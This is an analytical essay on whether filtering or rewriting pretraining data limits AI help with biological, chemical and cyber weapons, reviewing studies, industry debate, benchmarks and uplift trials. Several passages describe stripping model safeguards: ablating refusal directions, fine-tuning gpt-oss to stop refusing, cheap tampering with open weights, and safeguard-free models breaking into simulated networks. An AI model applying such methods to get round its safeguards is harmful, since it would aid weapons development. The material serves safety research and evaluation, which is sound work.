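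That resistance was fragile, though. When the researchers erased the internal direction associated with refusing, every model became vulnerable, and those trained with comments lost the most resistance. The team suggests that a model with a sharper representation of harm may be easier to tamper with, because an attacker can find that representation and reverse its effect. This would be a drawback of the clean concepts that Li, Chen and colleagues hope to produce, at least in open-weight models. Further training on harmless, educational chemistry text also raised compliance with direct harmful requests, from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Mixing in 5% safety examples prevented the rise, but someone who wants a compliant model will leave them out.

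### What deletion throws away

The other main argument for rewriting is that deleting harmful pages also removes useful information, but Maini and colleagues' benchmarks show little sign of a loss. On nine standard tests of reasoning and general knowledge, a model trained on raw data averaged 42.8%, one trained only on pages graded 0 averaged 42.7%, and one that also trained on rewritten pages averaged 43.5%. On TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts, the same models scored 35.2%, 34.6% and 33.0%, so the model with rewritten pages did worst. These tests may not cover what the deleted pages taught best, such as the history of atrocities, but they do not show that rewriting recovered lost knowledge.

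Better evidence comes from *Generative Data Refinement* (2025), in which Jiang, Araújo and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a model rewrite each document to meet a chosen standard while changing as little else as possible. They applied this to 100,000 pairs of messages from 4chan's politics board, and average toxicity fell from 0.19 to 0.13 on an automated scale. They also compiled about 5,000 questions on facts mentioned in the original messages. A model fine-tuned on the rewritten messages answered 92% correctly, more than it did before fine-tuning. So the rewriting reduced the toxicity and kept much of the information, as its designers intended. The facts were not hazardous, but nothing in the method suggests that the rewriter would remove hazardous facts unless asked to.

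In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues did ask for specific facts to be removed. They invented 10,000 companies and treated the identity of each incoming chief executive as private. A model trained on the original descriptions answered 32% of questions about public facts and 26% of those about private ones. A model trained on the rewritten descriptions answered 25% and 0%. An existing tool for removing personal data blanked out so many names that a model trained on its output could answer neither kind of question. Rewriting can therefore delete selected facts precisely, if the rewriter knows which ones to delete. That was easy here because the private details were in labelled fields. Picking out the details that matter in a technical paper would take an expert.

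Rewriting also takes a lot of computation. Jiang and colleagues estimate that in the worst case it takes about a third as much as training on the same data, although smaller rewriting models can reduce this and developers can reuse the rewritten text.

The broadest argument against discarding text comes from research on quality filters, which developers use to remove spam, gibberish and poorly written pages. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, asked whether such filters still help when computation is plentiful. They define the value of a dataset D as the lowest loss that any model can reach by training on it:

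L*(D) = min over M and N of ℓ(A(D, M, N))

Mohri and colleagues took about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and compared the whole sample with five filtered versions that kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of it. The smallest models did better on most of the filtered versions than on the whole sample. Models with 330 million parameters or more did best on the unfiltered sample after enough passes through the data. Even adding documents with their words in random order improved the larger models. The researchers suggest that this is because a scrambled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" and "Paris" together.

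The researchers predict from experiments with larger samples that training on an unfiltered archive of 240 trillion tokens would overtake training on one standard filtered version at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. They estimate that the largest recent training runs used about 5 × 10²⁶, which is about 2,000 times smaller, and expect filtering to remain important while computation is scarce.

The study gives developers a reason to be wary of discarding text in bulk. But its filters removed between half and nearly all of the data, and a filter for dangerous technical material would remove far less. In the corpus for *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, pages graded 3 or higher for any kind of harm made up 5.5% of the tokens. The study also did not test rewriting, and its results favour leaving pages as they are. If large models can extract useful information from scrambled pages, they should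 easily extract a procedure from a page that begins with a warning. Developers can expect framing to offer less protection as models get better at learning from poor text.

### Compliance, toxicity and knowledge

None of these projects tested whether a model had acquired hazardous knowledge. Maini and colleagues measured compliance on four sets of harmful requests. One of them, *HarmBench* (2024), includes requests about chemical and biological weapons and computer intrusion, as well as harassment, fraud and copyright violations. An automated judge decided whether each answer was a clear and substantial instance of the forbidden behaviour, and for programming requests it required code. The judge was not instructed to check whether the advice would work, so a fluent but useless protocol could count as a successful attack.

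The team's checks on the training data have a similar limitation. The team counted short phrases associated with various kinds of harm and found far fewer of them after rewriting. It took most of its categories from *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), a scheme for judging model responses. The scheme's category for weapons of mass destruction covers responses that enable, encourage or endorse making them, and excludes responses that contain facts about them. This exclusion makes sense for a benchmark that should not penalise a history lesson, but a count based on the scheme is weak evidence of whether technical details remain.

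Maini and colleagues did not run the WMDP benchmark, and they cite the paper that introduced it only in a discussion of unlearning. The benchmark might not have been very informative, because SafeLM's relatives scored between 27% and 29% on MMLU, a broad academic test with four options per question, where guessing gives 25%. Models this weak could show little expert knowledge of any kind. The fall from 38.8% to 8.4% is therefore good evidence about propensity after harmless fine-tuning, but it is compatible with hazardous knowledge having risen, fallen or stayed the same.

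## The case that deleting text is not enough either

Some researchers doubt that training text largely determines how much help the most capable models can give, an assumption shared by supporters of rewriting and supporters of deletion. If a model can search the web, read what it finds and reason about it, the knowledge stored in its parameters matters less, and so does the choice between rewriting a dangerous document and deleting it. In the rough formula misuse risk ≈ willingness × knowledge, "knowledge" then includes everything the model can recall, look up or work out, and editing the pretraining data affects only part of that.

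### Why Anthropic preferred another method

Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, made this case in a post on X. Anthropic had looked into deleting pretraining text to keep models from helping with chemical and biological weapons, but decided not to rely on it. Wei granted that the idea is attractive, because a developer whose model knows little about a dangerous subject does not have to worry about jailbreaks or stolen weights.

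Wei said that removing only text directly related to such weapons had "relatively small effects" on what models could do. Broader deletion had mixed results. More research might have improved them, but Wei thought success would probably require removing so much biology and chemistry that the models became far less useful to scientists. Wei was not sure the reduction in risk would justify that loss, and expected deletion to become less effective as models did more of their own research with tools. Anthropic had also tried filtering but did not get enough assurance from it. Wei did not rule out deletion for subjects with little beneficial use.

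The post gave no figures, and Anthropic had earlier published a result that sounded more encouraging. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to find harmful text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch without it. The models' advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33%, and they kept their beneficial capabilities. The two accounts may be compatible, because a model that loses a third of its advantage over guessing still has the other two-thirds. That is a good result for a filtering experiment, but it is not much use to a safeguards team that needs the model to be unhelpful on these topics.

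Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* (July 2026) criticises filtering on different grounds. It calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because each filtered model has one fixed set of capabilities. A company that wanted to serve both virologists and the public would have to train two expensive models. The post also acknowledges that some dual-use capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them.

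### O'Brien's reply

Kyle O'Brien, the lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, welcomed Wei's account but argued that researchers needed more evidence before changing their minds about filtering. Much of his reply consisted of questions about method.

O'Brien asked how rigorous the filter was. A list of forbidden words misses dangerous documents that use other terms and deletes harmless ones that use the listed words, so its failure would be weak evidence that a filter that checks documents in several stages would also fail. O'Brien also asked whether Anthropic had run the experiments Wei described or extrapolated from simpler ones.

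Wei also had not said how much dangerous ability the filtered models lost, compared with an unfiltered model, for each bit of neighbouring dual-use knowledge they lost. It was also unstated whether the tests were textbook questions, like those in WMDP, or longer practical tasks that experts had designed. The type of test matters because a filter that does well on textbook questions could still do badly on practical tasks.

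O'Brien then asked what Anthropic had done to limit the damage to useful science. It could have fine-tuned the filtered models on additional safe data, or carefully chosen replacements for the deleted documents. O'Brien's team had found that replacing flagged documents with extra copies of general biology text let the models keep most of the harmless knowledge they would otherwise have lost. If Anthropic had used unrelated web pages instead, that choice may have caused some of the loss of scientific knowledge that Wei attributed to deletion. But adding biology text could also increase the risk, since it gives a capable model more material from which to infer what is missing.

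O'Brien agreed that crude filtering would struggle to remove one narrow subject precisely. But he said his team's models of about 7 billion parameters scored near chance on WMDP without a notable loss in ordinary biology. He added that few people need advanced dual-use knowledge, so a developer could reserve a separate model with that knowledge for vetted users.

His last point was that users can easily remove any other safeguards from an open-weight model. Developers can debate whether deletion is worth the loss of scientific knowledge for a closed model like Anthropic's Claude, because other safeguards still protect it.

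Part of the disagreement comes from different standards of success. Wei wanted a model that would be unhelpful even with tools. O'Brien's models met a lower standard, since they only had to know little about the subject unaided and be hard to retrain. Neither result refutes the other. No one can tell how far Anthropic's experience generalises until it publishes its methods.

### What OpenAI found with gpt-oss

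The other evidence from a leading company concerns gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. OpenAI filtered the model's pretraining data using filters built for an earlier model, GPT-4o, and also cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes such filters as an additional layer of defence and explains that most of the effective measures come after pretraining, because filtering alone cannot address harms that depend on context.

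Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested what difference the cut in gpt-oss's biology training data had made. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that had similar scores on general tests but was trained without the same cut. They trained o4-mini not to refuse, using the same data as for gpt-oss, and expected it to do better than gpt-oss on biology, but it did not. The team concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

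This is weaker evidence against deletion than it first appears, because the difference the team identified between the models was that one had half as much biology data. Suppose a fact appears in k documents and a developer drops each document with probability 1/2. The chance of losing every copy is (1/2)ᵏ, or about 3% for a fact in five documents. Halving a dataset therefore leaves most repeated facts in place, whereas a targeted filter tries to catch every copy. The comparison also involved only one pair of models, which may have differed in other ways.

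The more informative experiment would be to train gpt-oss further on the deleted documents. If that made it much better at dangerous biology, it would show that the filter had removed something important. Wallace and colleagues suggest that their comparison gives some reason to expect no quick gains from extra biology text, but they note that they did not try restoring the deleted documents.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes an experiment that assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. OpenAI first trained the model with rewards for compliance, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without reducing general ability. It then trained the model to use a web browser on biology problems, including laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors. The resulting model beat o3,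 a stronger closed model, by one point on a test of tacit knowledge but did worse than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. It also did worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols. OpenAI concluded that even this version did not reach its "High" level of risk, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The experiment does not show how much filtering the training data contributed to that result.

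It does offer some support for Wei's point about tools. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from the browser, but in cybersecurity the browser hardly helped. The fine-tuned model did not try to use it on 74% of attempts and found useful information on only 4%. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach. Deleting text about software flaws would not affect general skills such as time management and persistence, which a model can also learn from ordinary programming work.

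### Working out what the developer deleted

Deletion could also fail without any search tool, if a model can infer the missing facts from the documents that remain. A good filter ensures that no remaining document states a deleted fact, so any single document leaves some uncertainty about it, but all the documents together could still remove that uncertainty entirely.

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether language models can make this kind of inference, which it calls inductive out-of-context reasoning. "Out-of-context" means that the clues appear only in training and not in the prompt. The researchers replaced the names of five cities with meaningless labels, such as "City 50337" for Paris. They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance or direction between a labelled city and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, for example that City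 50337 is about 16,900 kilometres from Sydney. One distance places a city on a circle, a second generally narrows it to two points, and a third decides between them, so the statements together identify Paris without naming it.

The team trained ten copies of the model on 25,225 examples each, or 5,045 per city, with some noise added to the distances. When asked which city a label stood for, the models gave the right name 56% of the time on average. They could also apply this to questions about food in the unnamed city, where they gave the correct dish a 57% probability against alternatives from neighbouring countries. The researchers also put up to 200 of the statements in the prompt of a model without the fine-tuning. That model essentially failed, although they did not let it reason step by step. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the team gave both models.

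This result has several limits. The models already knew where Paris is and what people eat there, so they only had to attach a new label to a familiar place. They also had thousands of relevant examples in a dataset built for the purpose. On a harder task, identifying the pair of arithmetic functions behind a set of numbers, they did better than the baseline but still poorly. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to make such inferences in situations that matter for safety. But models have since improved a great deal, and later work has found related abilities. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), for example, cites an experiment in which models could describe a behaviour they had learned during fine-tuning.

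How much a model can infer depends on what kind of fact is missing. Suppose a developer deletes every copy of the bread recipe with 500 grams of flour and 350 grams of water. Thousands of other bread recipes use similar proportions, so a model could still suggest a workable amount of water, but it could not guess that one particular baker always adds a spoonful of malt. Similarly, deleting the hazardous core should keep unusual details from a model much better than details that follow from standard practice.

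*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) states the limit formally. If D_H is a sample of harmful documents and Θ is the set of parameters after training without them, then complete deletion gives

I(D_H; Θ) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. This assumes that the harmful sample is statistically independent of the safe one. The parameters then reveal nothing about the deleted sample, but safe text can still have taught the model things that are useful for the same harmful task. In practice the assumption is also generous to deletion, because research papers on neighbouring subjects share methods and measurements.

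Two projects found that deletion becomes more effective as models grow, whereas it should become less effective if more capable models routinely filled the gaps. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that its filter became more effective with scale. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models of between 50 million and 5 billion parameters without virology data. Larger models fell further behind counterparts trained on all the data, and fine-tuning them on virology text closed less of the gap.

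These results are evidence against the simple version of the worry, but they don't settle it. Roland and colleagues measured how well a model predicts the next token of a virology text, which mainly tests what it has absorbed. A much larger model might predict such text poorly and still reach a dangerous answer by reasoning at length.

### Looking it up

Using a tool is easier than inferring a fact from scattered clues. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could already answer questions from a passage in the prompt, and a model with a browser can search for such a passage on its own. To stop a model from looking up dangerous information, a developer needs either a model that declines to do so or a system that monitors it. If either safeguard works, the argument goes, the developer could also apply it to stored knowledge and would not need to delete anything.

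Responding to a similar objection, Roland and colleagues argue that deletion still helps. A model that can recall a procedure can state it at once, whereas one that doesn't know it must first process a large amount of material, perhaps millions of tokens. This takes computing power, and on a closed service the developer can inspect the material and intervene before the model gives dangerous instructions. So deletion makes monitoring easier, even if it cannot replace it.

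A model that lacks knowledge of a field may also be worse at researching it. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out that human experts are better than other people at finding answers in their field, because they know what to look for and can recognise a good source. The same could be true of language models, but the team knew of no direct test on large ones. If it is true, access to tools matters less to this debate, because deletion protects against more than recall.

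### How two expert reviews judge deletion

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues call deletion effective against some undesired capabilities and find that it seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. They also warn about cost, filtering errors, the many languages of the web, and the difficulty of judging harm without context. They report that removing harmful examples can prevent malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though this may also weaken beneficial abilities. The *Singapore Consensus* gives a similar figure for biology. Both figures appear to come from *Deep Ignorance*, so they should not count as separate confirmations.

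The meaning of the figure is also in some doubt, because slow recovery does not by itself prove that the information is missing. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* describes a change to a model's internal coordinates that slows relearning without changing the model's outputs. Applied to the *Deep Ignorance* models, such a change could reverse which of them recovered faster, without any further deletion.

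Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, consider the evidence mixed. They contrast the successes in biology with gpt-oss, whose filtering they describe as ineffective, and suspect that implementation details matter. They think deleting text can give durable protection when it covers a whole field, but not when it covers only a niche scientific topic. This agrees with Wei about narrow deletion, but the drawbacks of broad deletion remain in dispute. They also leave open whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data in practice and whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering.

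### Classifiers and open-weight models

If stored knowledge is the wrong target, a developer has to control how people use the model. Wei prefers to do this with Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which read what a user sends or what the model is about to answer and stop the exchange if they detect prohibited content. They can catch a dangerous answer whether the model remembered it, inferred it or found it online. Wei adds that Anthropic can easily update the classifiers when someone discovers a new jailbreak. Changing what a filtered model knows would take another round of training.

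Bengio and colleagues rate content filters as very effective at reducing misuse, but note that they take extra computing power and that some attacks get past them. They therefore recommend combining several safeguards.

An attacker using an open-weight model can leave out the classifier, because it is a separate program. Casper and colleagues put downloads of gpt-oss-120b at more than 3 million a month, and say that even an attack requiring thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had come close to the performance of leading American models, so this lack of protection is no longer limited to weak models.

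Wei's argument is therefore much stronger for a company that hosts its own model than for one that publishes the weights. In July 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company wanted safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, but did not want to ban open-weight models. He was particularly worried about biology, where an attack might need only widely available materials while a defence could take years to organise. AE Studio worked with Anthropic on a method that keeps dangerous knowledge in separate compartments, which a developer can delete before releasing the weights. According to AE Studio's newsletter, *GRAM momentum edition*, Amodei also named this research as a promising way to make open-weight models safer.

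## How much of weapons uplift is written knowledge

Deletion and rewriting both act on text, so the choice between them matters only if a model's uplift comes from text. The case against rewriting rests on the assumption that a model helps an attacker mainly by supplying facts and procedures that somebody has written down. But an attacker may instead lack hands-on skill, equipment or materials, and some attacks need ideas that no document contains. How well the assumption holds varies between biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

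### What WMDP asks

The usual test for hazardous knowledge is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). Academics and technical consultants wrote its questions, which cost more than $200,000 to produce. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) explain in *The WMDP Benchmark* that the writers began with threat models, which describe how an attacker might use a language model at each stage of preparing an attack. They then wrote questions whose answers that attacker might need. Each question has four options, so guessing gives a score of about 25%. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The first version had 4,157 questions in three parts.

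| Part | Questions | Stages covered | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,520 | planning, building, testing, release | 81.6% |
| Cybersecurity | 2,225 | scouting a target, finding flaws, breaking in, keeping control | 51.8% |
| Chemistry | 412 | obtaining materials, making, purifying, transporting, deploying | 59.7% |

The questions are proxies because a public list of dangerous facts would help attackers. The team distinguished general science, which a model should keep, from hazardous knowledge, which nobody should publish, and wrote questions about what lies between the two. Each question covers something that leads up to the hazardous knowledge, is closely related to it or is one component of it. Experts removed any question they considered sensitive, and lawyers checked the rest against US export controls.

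The team had one way to check that the proxy worked. It had withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and it tested two models on them before and after using unlearning to suppress the models' knowledge of biological threats. Before and after unlearning, the models scored about as well on the withheld questions as on the public ones. This is reassuring, but the withheld questions had the same format as the public ones and probably shared their weaknesses.

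Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. They also warn that the biology part may over-represent memorised facts, because many of its questions came from open-access papers that models had probably trained on. A test made largely of published facts suits an experiment on whether deletion removes facts, but it cannot show how much of uplift comes from anything else.

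### Answering without the question

The biology part has a more basic fault, which is that the right answer is often the longest. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option gives a score of 46%. Question writers tend to add qualifications to the right answer to make it strictly true, and to leave the wrong ones short. For example, a question about why a loaf is dense might offer "stale salt", "a cold plate", "too much crust" and "a hurried first rise, which leaves too little gas in the dough", and a person who had never baked could pick the last.

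Using a version with 1,273 biology questions, the team showed three language models only the answer options. All three chose correctly on 405 questions. If the models had been guessing independently, they would all have been right on about 20. Some of these successes may reflect real knowledge, since a model can recognise that one option is a true statement about viruses. Even so, a model that could answer those 405 questions and guessed at the rest would score about 49%. O'Brien and colleagues had trained their unfiltered model only until it reached 50% on the public benchmark, so shortcuts could in principle account for nearly all of its score.

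They therefore made two repaired versions. The first drops the 405 questions and keeps the other 868. The second, with 1,076 questions, changes how the model answers. It never sees the options side by side. The researchers instead measure how surprising it finds each answer as a continuation of the question:

surprise(a) = exp( −(1/n) Σₜ log P(aₜ | question, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁; θ) )

Here n is the number of tokens in answer a, and the answer with the lowest value counts as the model's choice. Dividing by n keeps long answers from being penalized for their length. Researchers call this method a cloze test, after the classroom exercise of filling in a gap. The team left out questions that make no sense without a list of options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer.

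The cloze version prevents a model from comparing options, but it can give a low score to a model that knows a fact and assigns low probability to the benchmark's wording of it. Low scores for filtered models are more convincing on the repaired versions than on the original, and most convincing when the two repaired versions agree, although both still test recall.

### Troubleshooting

Laboratory work also requires knowing what to do when a correct procedure fails. The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting and colleagues, 2025) measures this kind of troubleshooting. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used it in a format where the person or model sees four to ten statements and must mark all the true ones and no others. Random guessing succeeds one time in 16 with four statements and one time in 1,024 with ten.

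Experts who had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could consult anything except colleagues and language models scored 22.2%. Novices with ordinary web search scored 5.1%, and those who could also use language models scored 27.7%. Zhang and colleagues also cite Götting's finding that the leading model of early 2025 did better than 94% of expert virologists on questions from their own specialities.

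People usually describe troubleshooting as something scientists learn at the bench. If a model trained mostly on text can do it, either much of that experience is written down or a model can work it out from what is written. Both possibilities support the view that text carries a good deal of practical uplift. They also make the knowledge harder to remove by deleting documents, because advice on why experiments fail is unlikely to be confined to a few documents with obvious titles. However, marking statements as true or false requires much less than rescuing an experiment.

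### Novices at a computer

Trials with people measure uplift more directly. Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten had no scientific background and answered written questions, sometimes with language models and sometimes without. The other 47 had scientific training and could program, and most of them did a single longer task, either with models or without. Across eight sets of tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours, access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The team describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure compares the odds of a correct answer. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

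The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the participants were not drawing on the models' full capabilities. Refusals were a small obstacle, as nearly 90% of the participants with models showed no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards.

Access to models made no difference on one of the eight sets, a long virology design task. Participants without models scored 58.2% and those with them scored 53.4%. The organisers had given everyone the published paper that described the underlying method, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this let participants read the information they needed instead of searching for it. If they are right, much of what models contribute is finding and supplying written information, as the case against rewriting assumes. The evidence is weak, though, because the organisers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models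 refused to help.

A larger trial found much less. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 people write plans for imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks. For most of these domains, participants had taken at least one relevant university course but had not finished a degree in the subject. Some used only web search, some used an unreleased model from the start, and some wrote a plan with web search and revised it with the model the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

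Before collecting the data, the team set a demanding standard for "material uplift". The model had to improve at least one measure of quality by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of the scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans, not the biological ones, met this standard.

The two trials' results are compatible. Zhang and colleagues counted exact answers to hard technical questions, while Gupta's experts judged whole plans, where a better answer at one step may not fix the rest. The trials also used different models. An earlier exercise by the research organisation RAND, which Gupta and colleagues summarise, also found no significant difference in the quality of plans, but it used models from the summer of 2023.

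### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that put 153 novices in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The organisers randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the web, and the other 76 to use the web alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

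The participants attempted five tasks that together imitate producing a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing virus particles and measuring RNA. They received goals but no protocols, and had to choose materials from a stock list that included irrelevant ones. The staff taught them laboratory safety and, before the random assignment, spent four hours teaching them general techniques for using language models, but nobody taught them how to do the experiments.

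The main measure was completion of the three central tasks, which four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) achieved. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the group without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The difference was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions (79.7% against 62.5%). The group with models also got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

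So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the web group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the central tasks. At the actual completion rates, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that models make success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with no benefit or with one that would worry a government, but probably not with a fourfold gain like the one on computer tasks.

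Both groups could read the web, so the trial measured what a model adds to a search engine, not how much written knowledge matters in itself. If a model that has all of this knowledge adds little to a search engine, a developer who deletes the knowledge from the model can prevent only a little uplift.

Knowledge can also be recorded without being written. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. A video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold a bottle so that nothing falls in. Editing a model's training text would not remove such videos.

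*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, compares the laboratory trial with the study by Zhang and colleagues and concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. It adds that people with basic university training may benefit more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can tell when an answer is wrong. Hong and colleagues explain their own result similarly. In the DNA task, models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a beginner was unlikely to notice.

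### Tacit knowledge and materials

Tacit knowledge is skill that people acquire through practice and cannot easily put into words. Sceptics about AI-assisted weapons argue that the main obstacles are tacit knowledge and access to equipment and materials. On their view, a person with every relevant document would still fail, so it matters little whether a developer deletes, rewrites or keeps those documents. The laboratory trial seems to support this view, even though its participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as an attacker would.

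However, an obstacle can stop most attempts and still leave knowledge important. Suppose success requires a person to get past three independent obstacles:

chance of success ≈ knowledge × skill × materials

Each term is the chance of getting past one barrier. An amateur making a tiered wedding cake might have a 20% chance of knowing enough, a 10% chance of having steady enough hands and a 50% chance of finding the right equipment. Multiplied together, these give a 1% chance of a good cake. If a model raises the first figure to 80%, the chance of success rises to 4%. Nearly all attempts still fail, but four times as many succeed. The same increase would be alarming if each success could kill thousands of people. But if the materials are impossible to get, the chance of success is zero, and more knowledge doesn't raise it.

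The obstacles are not really independent, since some knowledge helps a person obtain equipment and materials. Li and colleagues use this point to defend testing knowledge. They add that automated laboratories, outsourcing and community laboratories may reduce practical obstacles over time, and that someone who knows about more dangerous options can do more damage if an attempt succeeds.

Some skills that scientists consider tacit may also be easier to learn from public sources than they suppose. Growing cells depends on sterile technique and on judging the cells by eye, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. More than half of Hong's web-only group succeeded without a mentor. That result counts against the sceptics, but it isn't evidence of uplift from language models, because the group had no access to them.

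The trial's age matters more, because its participants used models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, especially if developers connect models to specialised tools or automated equipment. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The laboratory trial reduces that uncertainty only for models that are now more than a year old.

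In biology, the assumption holds well for technical problems that a person can solve at a desk, including many troubleshooting problems. It holds less well for whole plans, and for bench work the measured benefit was small and uncertain. Hazardous biology that a developer keeps in rewritten form is still useful to an attacker, particularly one with enough training to apply it. Deleting it would not change the practical obstacles.

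### Chemistry

There is much less evidence on chemistry. Chemistry makes up a tenth of the original WMDP questions, and the laboratory trial did not cover it. Li and colleagues describe severe practical obstacles. A person working outside a regulated laboratory cannot rely on the large suppliers and will struggle with any reaction that needs careful temperature control or the exclusion of air.

The planning trial by Gupta and colleagues is the best available evidence on uplift. Experts rated the model's instruction as equal to or better than an expert's in 69% of the chemistry plans made with it, compared with 19% of the biology plans. Yet the chemistry plans were no better technically than those of people with web search. Participants who used the model to revise a plan improved its operational parts, which did not depend on science, but not by enough to count as material uplift.

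A likely explanation is that the relevant chemistry is written down and people can find it with a search engine. If so, the knowledge does consist of facts and procedures, as assumed, but a model that has learned them would add little to what a person can already look up. This could change if models became much better than search engines at adapting a published procedure to poor equipment, which takes judgement as well as facts.

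Li and colleagues tested unlearning on biology and cybersecurity but not on chemistry, because they doubted that the reduction in risk would justify the harm to a model's general abilities. A developer could reasonably delete detailed weapons procedures, which have few legitimate readers, and leave ordinary chemistry alone. The experiments so far do not show how much uplift this would prevent.

### Cybersecurity

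An attack on a computer network requires no laboratory or manual skill. A model can carry out the steps itself, check within seconds whether each one worked and try something else if it didn't. Practical obstacles therefore give less protection than they do in biology. Deleting written facts may also give less protection, because much of the work is analysing a system that no document describes.

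WMDP reflects this to some extent. Nearly half of its cybersecurity questions, 1,090 of 2,225, involve analysing program code or network data. Someone who had memorised a textbook would still have to work out what a particular piece of code does. This may be why GPT-4 scored only 51.8% on the cybersecurity questions, compared with 81.6% on the biology questions.

Newer tests are far more realistic. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Its designers reviewed the network's security and left no deliberate way in, so a model had to find one. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help, and that its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.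 EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) adds that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before a technical fault stopped the twelfth, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

The conditions favoured the models, because the institute had switched off their safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave them a head start. But these conditions do not explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed. OpenAI probably trained all three models on much the same public writing about computer security, and if so, the newer ones succeeded mainly because they reason better and are more persistent. The institute's accompanying post, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, reports that both successful models did original security research.

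Recall can help even less in finding flaws that nobody has reported, since no training document describes them. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of this ability on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14%, 15% and 17% respectively. Neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

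The AI Security Institute had reached a similar view earlier in the year, after Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's previous simulated attack on a company network. The model finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder reports that the institute regards such abilities as a by-product of general progress in autonomy, reasoning and coding. The failures of gpt-oss in cybersecurity also fit this view, because their causes were mostly general.

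Written knowledge still matters. The models that broke into Zero Energy were surely trained on text about operating systems, network protocols and common programming mistakes. Less skilled attackers depend more on written material. Li and colleagues point out that an expert can take years to find a flaw and write a program to exploit it, but once somebody has packaged the result in a tool, people with much less skill can use it. Deleting detailed accounts of known attacks could therefore make a weak model less useful to an unskilled attacker.

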